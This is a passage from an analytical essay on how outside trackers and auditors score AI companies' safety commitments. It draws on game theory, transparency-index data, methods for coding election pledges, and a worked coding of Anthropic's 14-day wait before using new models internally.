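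Better information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is slightly behind may cut precautions to catch up. Trackers mostly report on safeguards, not capabilities. But system cards describe both, so a scorer who persuades companies to publish more may also help rivals learn how far behind they are.

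Companies can also make themselves less vulnerable to a wrong verdict. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that a company is more likely to cooperate when it loses less if the others don't. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.5 lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to one-third. A's 47% confidence would then be enough, so the false alarm would not change its decision. Short delays might have this effect, since a company that waits a few weeks risks less than one that promises to wait indefinitely.

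### What if rivals will race anyway?

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in February 2026 that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't see the race as a coordination problem. Such a company prefers a race to a joint pause because racing gives it a chance to overtake. In the game, its payoff might be 1 if both companies hold back and 2 if both race. It would then race whatever A did, and A could not persuade it to hold back by being trustworthy or by threatening to retaliate.

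If A already expects this, the tracker has little influence on A's choice. With the original payoffs and error rates, one verdict can change A's decision only if A's initial confidence in B is between 20% and 90%. Below 20%, A won't hold back even after a clean verdict, and above 90%, it will hold back even after a flag.

Karnofsky's view is stronger when there are more than two companies. Suppose company A benefits from holding back only if all four of its rivals do, and it believes each has an independent 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all four hold back is only 41%, well below two-thirds. If A is sure that one of the four will race, verdicts about the other three make no difference to its decision.

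People in the industry have since described coordination as worth attempting. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which he called the key step in making such commitments verifiable. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman offered a starting point for shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

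None of this refutes Karnofsky, who allowed that the situation could change. A company that intends to race can also call for shared standards. The employees' statement fits both views, because a company would feel pressure not to slow down alone whether it was in a stag hunt or in a race that nobody wants to stop. But Amodei's emphasis on verification makes most sense if at least some companies would hold back once they were confident that others were doing the same. The accuracy of verdicts matters a lot to those companies.

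Even if Karnofsky is right about pausing, a company that had already decided to race could cite a false alarm as its excuse. Karnofsky also expects companies to compete on the visible quality of their risk reports and safety plans, which outsiders will compare. If those outsiders reward polished reports over candid ones, companies will compete to write polished reports.

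## Do harsh or mistaken scores make companies publish less?

Critics can catch a company breaking a detailed promise, but they have much less to say about a company that promised nothing specific. If companies notice this, they may publish less.

Mistaken verdicts can deter a company from publishing a promise it would have kept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a checkable promise gains a company 1 unit of goodwill from customers and recruits, and a public accusation of breaking it loses the company 8. If the tracker wrongly accuses 5% of promise-keepers, a company that is certain to keep its promise should still publish it, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which is less than the gain of 1. If the tracker wrongly accuses 20%, the expected loss rises to 1.6 and the company does better to stay silent.

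Accurate verdicts can also deter companies from making promises. If a company has a 20% chance of falling short, and a tracker catches 90% of breaches and makes no false accusations, the company expects to lose 0.2 × 0.9 × 8 = 1.44 by publishing, which is enough to deter it. Readers lose little if the unpublished promise was empty, but they lose something if it was ambitious and making it would have led the company to try harder. If critics treated an honestly reported miss more gently, so that the loss was 4 instead of 8, the expected loss would fall to 0.72 and the company would publish. Marking companies down for silence also makes publishing more attractive. Whether that outweighs the deterrent effect depends on how companies behave.

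### An account from inside Anthropic

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has given the most detailed insider account of these pressures. He joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on that policy, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. He knows the subject firsthand, but he also has a strong incentive to show that the old policy did harm.

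He thinks critics have made people afraid of making mistakes, admitting them and changing rules that don't work. He helped develop the idea of these policies, and he says he would have designed a less ambitious first policy if he had foreseen the reaction to later changes. This is the plainest statement of the worry, but it is hypothetical and doesn't show that any company made its policy less ambitious for this reason.

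Karnofsky also describes pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to meet the security requirements for its higher capability thresholds in time, so finding that a model had crossed one would have forced the company to pause or slow down. Gallagher quotes him on the "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Most of this pressure came from what Anthropic stood to lose by pausing, but critics added to it by making the promise embarrassing to drop.

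Karnofsky also warns that employees who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but neglect its purpose. His own example looks more like a misjudged priority than an evasion. To meet its security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

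Karnofsky's comments on outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more direct evidence. Anthropic has promised to commission these reviews only at a very high level of capability, partly because it feared a mistaken verdict. Karnofsky explains that a reviewer would have great credibility and see confidential material, which is hard to argue about in public, so Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable judgment. He also cites, among other reasons, a lack of experience with such reviews and the difficulty of finding reviewers without ties to the company. He says Anthropic wants to start regular reviews well before it has to.

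Parts of his account assume that companies have critics. He credits the published policy with getting Anthropic to build stronger defenses against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have. Employees who wanted to loosen a safeguard were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. He expects embarrassment to keep companies working toward their published goals, but a missed goal isn't very embarrassing if nobody outside the company is checking. His evidence supports treating honest revisions fairly more than it supports scrutinizing companies less.

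### Why did Anthropic write a thinner document?

The worry might also seem to explain why Anthropic complied with SB 53 through its thinner Frontier Compliance Framework instead of its main policy. Gallagher considers this choice revealing because Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and concludes that the company treated binding legislation "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

Fear of criticism is a poor explanation, because Anthropic left the detailed policy on its website, where watchdogs could still hold the company to it. Anthropic avoided the risk of a legal penalty for breaking that policy. A cautious lawyer would recommend that to any company, regardless of its scores. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework.

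The timing suggests another reason. Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite since February 2025, so by the end of that year Anthropic probably knew the old policy might not last. If it had used that policy to comply with SB 53, it would have been legally bound by a pause commitment it dropped two months later. This is an inference, and only Anthropic's internal records could show how much the planned rewrite mattered.

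xAI did the opposite of what the worry predicts. After critics caught it exceeding its own limit on dishonesty, it kept the same number in its next framework. A company that had learned to fear specific promises would have deleted the number. xAI may simply not have been paying attention, but in this case a well-founded and embarrassing accusation did not make the promise any vaguer.

### Companies that kept answering

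The Future of Life Institute's safety survey is voluntary, so answering it should be one of the first things companies give up if grades lead them to disclose less. Cumming (2025), announcing the institute's Winter 2025 index in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, presented the participation of five leading companies as a first and "a win for transparency". Five of the eight companies in that index answered the survey, as did five of the nine in the next edition, in the summer. xAI had stopped answering, so at least one company that had not answered in the winter did so in the summer.

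No company scored above a C+ in either edition of the index, and most scored far lower, yet participation in its survey held steady. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says companies discuss the index internally. He has an interest in saying so, but the steady participation is consistent with his claim. However, answering a survey is less risky than making a promise and earns credit in the index, so a company could answer every question and still write a vaguer framework.

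Companies have also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Wan and colleagues note that Google expanded its framework to cover harmful manipulation, a risk named in the EU's Code of Practice. Criticism hasn't stopped companies from writing frameworks, but this evidence doesn't show what they would have written if no law had been coming.

Security is a better example of scoring that led companies to publish more. Wang and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2024, eleven of sixteen companies had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of thirteen companies described their protections, and they credit some of the new disclosures to their index. The improvement is hard to measure because the two studies covered different companies and used different criteria. But Anthropic and Google, which cite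 security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to get the point.

### Did companies disclose less, or did the test get harder?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available record of disclosure over time because its team has scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators in three editions. Stanford CRFM started it in 2023, partly to encourage companies to share more. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. These averages alone don't establish that companies disclosed more at first and then less because they grew tired of being scored.

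The method changed between editions, though. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same indicators, but the companies wrote their own reports, which could include facts they had never published. The companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Much of the rise in 2024 therefore came from new disclosure, prompted by a direct request. Some of the rise may also have come from public information that the researchers had missed in 2023.

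In 2025 Wan and colleagues kept nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and revised, split or merged others to produce the remaining 36. Some became stricter. For instance, a company used to get credit for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Seven companies wrote their own reports, down from fourteen, and the researchers compiled reports for six others, including newcomers such as xAI and DeepSeek. Company-written reports scored about twice as high on average, partly because a company can reveal things that no outsider could find.

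The decline looks much smaller in a comparison of the same companies.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14 in 2024, 13 in 2025) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

(The 2025 paper gives two different scores each for Meta and Anthropic. The table uses the higher ones, 31 and 46, because they match the published average.)

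Most of the 17-point drop therefore comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored and who wrote the reports. The stricter indicators could account for the remaining two points, or could hide an improvement. Some companies' scores changed far more than this two-point average drop. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

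Some companies withdrew information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. The Israeli company AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues also list Mistral's move from an open model to a closed one, though that is more a change of business strategy than a decision to say less about the same thing.

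No company said it withheld information because it feared a bad score. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google said that figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Of the ten companies that took no part in 2025, one said it wasn't an AI developer, one thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a company serving businesses, and one said its team was too busy. Companies would be unlikely to admit that they feared a bad score, but the commercial reasons are plausible on their own. They probably also explain why companies still withhold how much computing power they use for training, since publishing that figure wouldn't create a promise that a watchdog could catch them breaking. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could publish it immediately.

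The pattern across companies is also evidence against the worry that harsh scores make companies publish less. Amazon scored 12 in 2023 and AI21 Labs scored 25, among the lowest that year. By 2025 they had gained 27 and 41 points. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Extreme scores tend to move toward the middle anyway, so the low scores may not have caused the improvement, but they clearly didn't make Amazon and AI21 Labs stop publishing.

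In 2025 the researchers also showed each company a provisional score before publication. Companies then clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. Some of the increase came from fixing misunderstandings, but a disappointing score often led companies to disclose more while they could still change it.

### The objection from open-model researchers

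Scoring may also lead companies to publish more text that is less useful. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) raised this concern in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, the month the index first appeared. They argued that the index mostly measured how well a company documented a commercial product, and that companies could raise their scores by hiring people to write about every item on the list. They called this "a mostly pay-to-win game". They thought OpenAI deserved no points for explaining how it built GPT-4, but the index gave GPT-4 half of the available points in two relevant categories.

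The critics also argued that the index penalized open research. BLOOM-Z, a model that a large group of researchers built in the open, scored 53. The critics rescored it at 87 after counting information in its research paper and objecting to questions that didn't apply to it. For example, a project that gives its model away can't report how many people use it, and asking about data workers' wages makes little sense if the researchers did the work themselves. The critics had an interest in the result, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. Some of their examples are still convincing, because anyone can check whether a fact is in a published paper.

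The index's team addressed several of these objections in later editions. It let companies write their own reports, which made the researchers less likely to overlook a document. In 2025, a company that didn't have a figure could get credit for saying so and naming the supplier that did, which helps developers who rent computers. The team also began to require published code and prompts before it would call an evaluation reproducible. Nathan Lambert, the lead critic, was among those who reviewed the new indicators. Wan and colleagues now say plainly that they are measuring companies, as the critics had said the index did.

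The objection about gaming still stands. Wan and colleagues report that disclosures have become longer, sometimes only because companies now explain why they are withholding something. Almost every entry in IBM's report follows the format of the examples the team had supplied. This makes the report easy to score, and IBM disclosed things no other company did, but it also shows how closely a company will follow the wording of a test.

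The index scored Hugging Face for BLOOM-Z, and the project's supporters thought the score was far too low. Hugging Face still took part again in 2024, with two partners and a different model, StarCoder, and came first with a score of 85. Openness is central to Hugging Face's business, so a more secretive company might have reacted differently.

### Quiet hotels and busy law schools

Researchers who study environmental claims call it "greenhushing" when companies do more than they say. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2017) compared audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with their websites and found that the businesses mentioned only 30% of their sustainability practices. But the owners were mainly concerned about how customers would react, not about watchdogs.

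Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis found in *Strategic Silence* (2018) that some companies that had earned a place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index kept quiet about it when publicity could expose them to charges of hypocrisy. An AI company with a reputation for safety could have the same reason to say little about its promises. The companies in the study hid very little, since anyone could look up the index's members, but outsiders may have no other way to learn about an AI company's safety practices if the company doesn't disclose them.

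Rankings can also change what organizations do. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described changes that American law schools made in response to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, few of which improved the training of lawyers. Schools moved scholarship money toward applicants with high test scores and spent heavily on brochures meant to impress the people who rated them. Some put students with weaker scores into part-time programs that the ranking left out, or gave graduates temporary jobs to improve the school's employment figures.

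Law schools had strong reasons to respond to their ranking because applicants used it to choose between them. Few people choose a chatbot by its safety grade, so most AI companies have less reason to change. IBM is more like a law school because it uses its transparency score to sell to businesses. The study suggests that a company in IBM's position will adapt to the scoring criteria rather than publish less, and that scorers should watch for disclosures made only to earn points.

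A ranking's influence can also fade. Ranking Digital Rights grades technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Its scorers wrote in an article published by the German internet research institute HIIG that 17 of 22 companies made meaningful improvements between 2017 and 2018. In its first assessment of the largest companies in three years, Ranking Digital Rights (2025) found that they were stagnating and in some cases "retreating from transparency entirely". Companies may retreat because criticism is harsh, but also because it has become infrequent, or because of politics and competition.

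### What would a good test look like?

The ideal test would compare companies that received a harsh score with similar companies that did not. Bommasani and colleagues point to facial recognition research as a model. Researchers reported that three companies' systems were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others, and those companies then reduced the differences considerably. A year later, two companies that the first study had not covered still had large differences.

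The 2024 transparency index allows a rough version of the same comparison. The team asked 19 developers to submit reports. Eight of the ten it had scored in 2023 agreed, as did six of the nine it had not. The returning developers averaged 58.3 and the newcomers 57.5. Low public scores in 2023 therefore didn't drive many developers away or make those that returned noticeably more or less open than the newcomers. But the groups are small, the newcomers could also read the 2023 questions, and companies that expected to do badly may have declined.

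Letter grades offer a cleaner comparison, because companies just above and just below a grade boundary have almost the same record but get different headlines. OpenAI, for example, narrowly missed a C+ in the Summer 2026 safety index. If harsh grades make companies publish less, those just below a boundary should publish less afterwards than those just above it. A researcher would have to combine many scorecards and years to find enough cases.

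To estimate the effect of mistaken verdicts, a researcher could take accusations that later proved false and compare each accused company with one that made a similar change unnoticed. The researcher would count checkable promises, such as those with a date, a number or a named action, rather than measure document length, because a longer document can contain fewer of them. If the accused companies went from 40 such promises to 34 on average and the others from 40 to 38, the accusations would have led to an estimated loss of four promises per company. The people counting shouldn't know which companies had been accused.

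The researcher should also separate subjects that involve trade secrets from those that don't. A company may stop publishing its computing power to hide it from competitors, but keeping secrets is a much weaker reason to delete a deadline for publishing safety reports. The law now requires large developers to publish a framework, so any effect of criticism should appear in the details that the law doesn't require.

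## How could commitments be tracked more accurately?

Political scientists have checked for decades whether parties keep their election promises. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson, Terry Royed, Elin Naurin and colleagues pooled more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. They could combine the results because they shared a definition. A statement counts as a pledge only if it commits the party to a specific action or outcome and an observer can determine whether it happened. Each pledge is then rated as fully fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled. By this measure, many governing parties keep far more of their promises than their reputation suggests.

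"Publish a safety framework by February 2025" would pass this test, but "prioritize research on societal risks" would not. A tracker of AI commitments should still list promises that fail it and mark them "not testable", so that readers can see how much of a policy can't be checked.

Jonathan Mellon, Christopher Prosser and colleagues argue in *Which Promises Actually Matter?* (2023) that a simple count of kept pledges gives every pledge equal weight, although voters care much more about some than others. If Anthropic had kept dozens of small reporting promises in the year it dropped its pause commitment, its "percentage kept" would still have been high. A tracker can avoid this problem by deciding which promises are central before checking any of them, and by publishing each verdict separately.

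### From a document to a record

A tracker should start by saving a dated copy of every version of each document, blog post and web page where a company makes promises. Anthropic keeps a public archive of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with the date each version took effect, but a tracker still needs its own copies because the company decides what goes into the archive. ConductAtlas already logs edits to companies' web pages automatically.

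The next step is to quote the exact clause, with the version and page number. METR does this for twelve companies, and SaferAI attached quotations to its 780 scores. Even careful writers can make mistakes when they paraphrase, as Gallagher did with xAI's dishonesty rate.

The tracker then records who is bound, what they must do, by when or for how long, and under which conditions. It should also note how firmly the company committed. AI Lab Watch advised companies to explain their plans but distinguish them from binding commitments, and when a company makes that distinction, the tracker has to preserve it.

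No AI tracker appears to record all these fields for every promise. The closest example is a company's own record, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which lists each goal the company has completed or substantially changed, with its original wording, target date and outcome. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, by January 1, 2027. It recorded the goal as completed on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. Readers can check that the goal didn't change to fit the result, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

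### Two verdicts for each promise

Trackers should judge the text of each promise separately from the company's conduct. They can rate the text as unchanged, stronger, weaker, mixed or withdrawn, and note which dimension changed. For conduct, they can record the promise as kept, partly kept, broken, not yet due, unknown or disputed. A single label such as "failed" would hide the difference between Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, which weakened the text but did not itself break a rule, and xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which broke a rule whose text had not changed. The Midas Project's Watchtower already distinguishes changes to policies from violations of them.

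"Unknown" should mean that the tracker searched and found no adequate evidence, and the entry should list where it looked. "Disputed" suits cases such as OpenAI's clause on misaligned models, where the two sides mostly agree about what the company did but disagree about what it had promised. No AI tracker appears to use "disputed" as a standard verdict. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that tracks presidents' promises, can rate them as stalled or in the works as well as kept or broken.

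A tracker could overuse these categories to avoid making judgments, since a company can dispute anything. The company should have to support a denial with either a reading that the commitment's wording allows or evidence that the tracker has the facts wrong.

### Coders, replies and corrections

Two people should code each promise independently from the same archived documents, then publish their rate of agreement from before they discussed their differences. Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct that rate for chance agreement. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

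Wang and colleagues reported 75.6% agreement between coders for the White House pledges. If each coder gave a pass about 53% of the time, which was the average score, they would agree by chance in 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50%, of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then roughly (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51. That is "moderate" agreement on the scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Wang and colleagues called the agreement "substantial", which is one step higher on that scale.

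Reporting agreement between coders separately for each field would help. If coders nearly always agree on the deadline but not on the conditions, the conditions are probably vague, and the tracker can ask the company to clarify them before they matter.

The tracker should send the company the quotation, the coding and the draft verdict, set a fixed deadline for a reply, and publish any reply beside the verdict. The Foundation Model Transparency Index already shows companies their provisional scores.

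When a published verdict is corrected, a log should give the old verdict, the new one, the date and the reason, as Fortune did for its story about OpenAI and SB 53. Scorers also need to keep track of versions of their own work. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting all its peers' best practices would score 51% in one version of their study and 54% in another. The gap comes from risk analysis, where the best available score is 28% in one version and 39% in the other. Anyone who quotes the overall score needs to say which version it comes from.

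### Coding Anthropic's 14-day wait

The procedure can be illustrated with a recent promise by Anthropic to wait before using its newest models to help build their successors. Dario Amodei announced it in an essay on November 30, 2026. He wants to prevent AI systems from improving one another faster than people can follow. The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls the promise inadequate.

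| Field | Coding | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Where the promise appears | The chief executive's essay | Whether Anthropic will add it to a formal policy |
| Who is bound | Anthropic | Whether partners with early access are included |
| Which models | "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" | Whether this means Anthropic's frontier or the industry's, and who decides |
| What Anthropic must not do | Use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" | Whether everyday coding help for researchers counts |
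| For how long | The first 14 days after training | When training ends |
| Exceptions | Safety and security work | How to treat research that serves both purposes |
| Dependence on rivals | None | |
| Firmness | "will", but "as an experiment" | When and how the experiment ends |

The exception comes from a secondary source, Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), so a coder should check it against the full essay. Parekh also reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments and not permanent commitments, while others have written only that Anthropic "committed" to the wait. The wait passes the election researchers' test because it is a specific restraint that someone with enough access could check. A coder could fairly describe it as a temporary commitment with no end date.

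Where the promise was made affects which rules a breach would violate. Anthropic updated the web page for its scaling policy on December 2, two days after the essay, but the current version was still 3.4, from July. Breaking the promise to wait would therefore not violate that policy. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, so it probably doesn't cover a promise in an essay either.

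A coder must also distinguish the promise from a proposal in the same essay. Amodei suggests that the law should impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. That is a reasonable criticism, but Anthropic wouldn't break its promise by using a new model on day 15.

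The start date is the weakest part of the wording. Three weeks before the essay, annawang (2026) noted in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a company setting a waiting period has to specify how long it lasts, what it blocks and when the clock starts. The clock could start with the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), the final one, or one that closely resembles the model the company eventually uses. Suppose Anthropic finished the main training of a model on March 1 and the last round of refinement on April 15. A two-week wait counted from the end of the main training would end on March 15, a month before the model was finished. If the wait were counted from the end of refinement, it would end on April 29.

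Estimates of how much the wait would slow AI progress belong in a separate assessment of the promise's value, because Anthropic could keep the promise even if the wait achieved nothing. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. Both estimates come from the same group's forecasting model and are very uncertain.

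### Which events would settle it?

Trackers should write down what would count as a breach before any evidence appears, so that neither their opinion of Anthropic nor the company's explanation can change the test afterwards.

| Later event | Verdict on the text | Verdict on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet finished training a model that the promise covers | Unchanged | Not yet due |
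| Outside evaluators check the records and find no forbidden use for 14 days | Unchanged | Kept, for that model |
| Anthropic reports that it waited, but nobody outside has checked | Unchanged | Unknown; the company says it kept the promise |
| Records show researchers using the model on day 9 to design its successor's training | Unchanged | Broken |
| The same records appear, but Anthropic plausibly describes the work as safety research | Unchanged | Disputed |
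| Anthropic extends the wait to 30 days | Stronger | Judge later models by the new length |
| Anthropic announces that the experiment is over, then uses its next model at once | Withdrawn | Not broken |
| Anthropic uses a model at once and later explains that the experiment had already ended | Withdrawn | Broken |

The last verdict can be disputed, because Anthropic didn't promise to say when the experiment ended. But readers have no other way to know when the wait no longer applies, and Anthropic could easily have set an end date.

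The first clear test may be months away, because Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model until January at the earliest. Its risk reports could then provide some evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on unreleased models and on the review before internal use. A later edition could state when each model finished training and when it was first used in capabilities research. Without those dates or an outside check, a tracker would most likely have to record the result as "unknown".

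annawang proposes a way to fix the start date. The company would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and nobody could use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until the required number of days had passed. The auditor could later confirm that the model in use matched the one on file. This rule is also easier to check than Anthropic's because it blocks almost all use, so a record of who had access would reveal most breaches. Anthropic blocks only one purpose, so a checker would have to find out what people were doing with the model.

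### What can an outside auditor add?

An auditor who can read internal records and interview staff could turn many "unknown" verdicts into "kept" or "broken". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September that its reports can't do this alone, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The following month, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times, and Amodei writes that the company has begun working with evaluators based in its offices.

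Other companies are due to follow. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. This promise is easy to code because it specifies the companies, a single action and a date. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies could hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

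The main objection to audits is that passing one proves little if the company wrote itself a weak standard. Gallagher raised this about Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for pausing. An auditor can confirm that a company considered pausing, but not whether it should have paused. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar gap. If Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, it could decide that none do, and an auditor who accepts its decisions could report perfect compliance.

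The objection is right about what a pass means, but an audit can still be useful. If a company fails its own easy test, that is a serious finding. An auditor can also list the clauses that were too vague to test, and publish dates and measurements that let others apply a stricter standard. In the legislation Amodei proposes, as Lifland quotes it, evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are "adequate" as well as whether they operate as described. Critics have reason to dismiss an audit that checks only whether the practices operate as described.

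Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The details may not carry over to AI, because judging a company's safeguards is harder than measuring emissions, but letting AI companies hire their own auditors repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

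### What careful tracking costs

If twelve companies have 40 checkable promises each, and two coders each spend half an hour on every promise, one round of coding takes 480 hours, or twelve weeks of full-time work for one person. This excludes time spent resolving disagreements or writing to companies. That is a lot of work for a tracker like the Midas Project, which had one employee in 2025. AI Lab Watch's author intended to keep his list of commitments up to date, but later stopped maintaining the site.

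The results are also hard to promote. A verdict such as "Unknown, pending evidence about internal use" won't make a headline, and a funder who wants to influence companies may prefer a ranking that journalists will quote. Small trackers could use the full procedure only for the most important promises, such as those on pausing and security, and label everything else as the work of one coder.

A verdict can come too late to be useful. For example, by the time two coders had assessed the 14-day wait and Anthropic had replied, the 14 days would be over. A tracker can reduce this problem by publishing the quotation and the known facts on the first day, marked "under review", and adding the verdict later.

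The right of reply also biases verdicts in companies' favor, because companies will correct the mistakes that hurt them and keep quiet about those that help. Suppose a tracker drafts 100 verdicts, of which ten are too harsh and ten too lenient. If the companies get all ten harsh ones fixed, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but every remaining error favors a company. The tracker can limit this bias by showing the same drafts to critics and former employees, who have more reason to look for verdicts that are too lenient.
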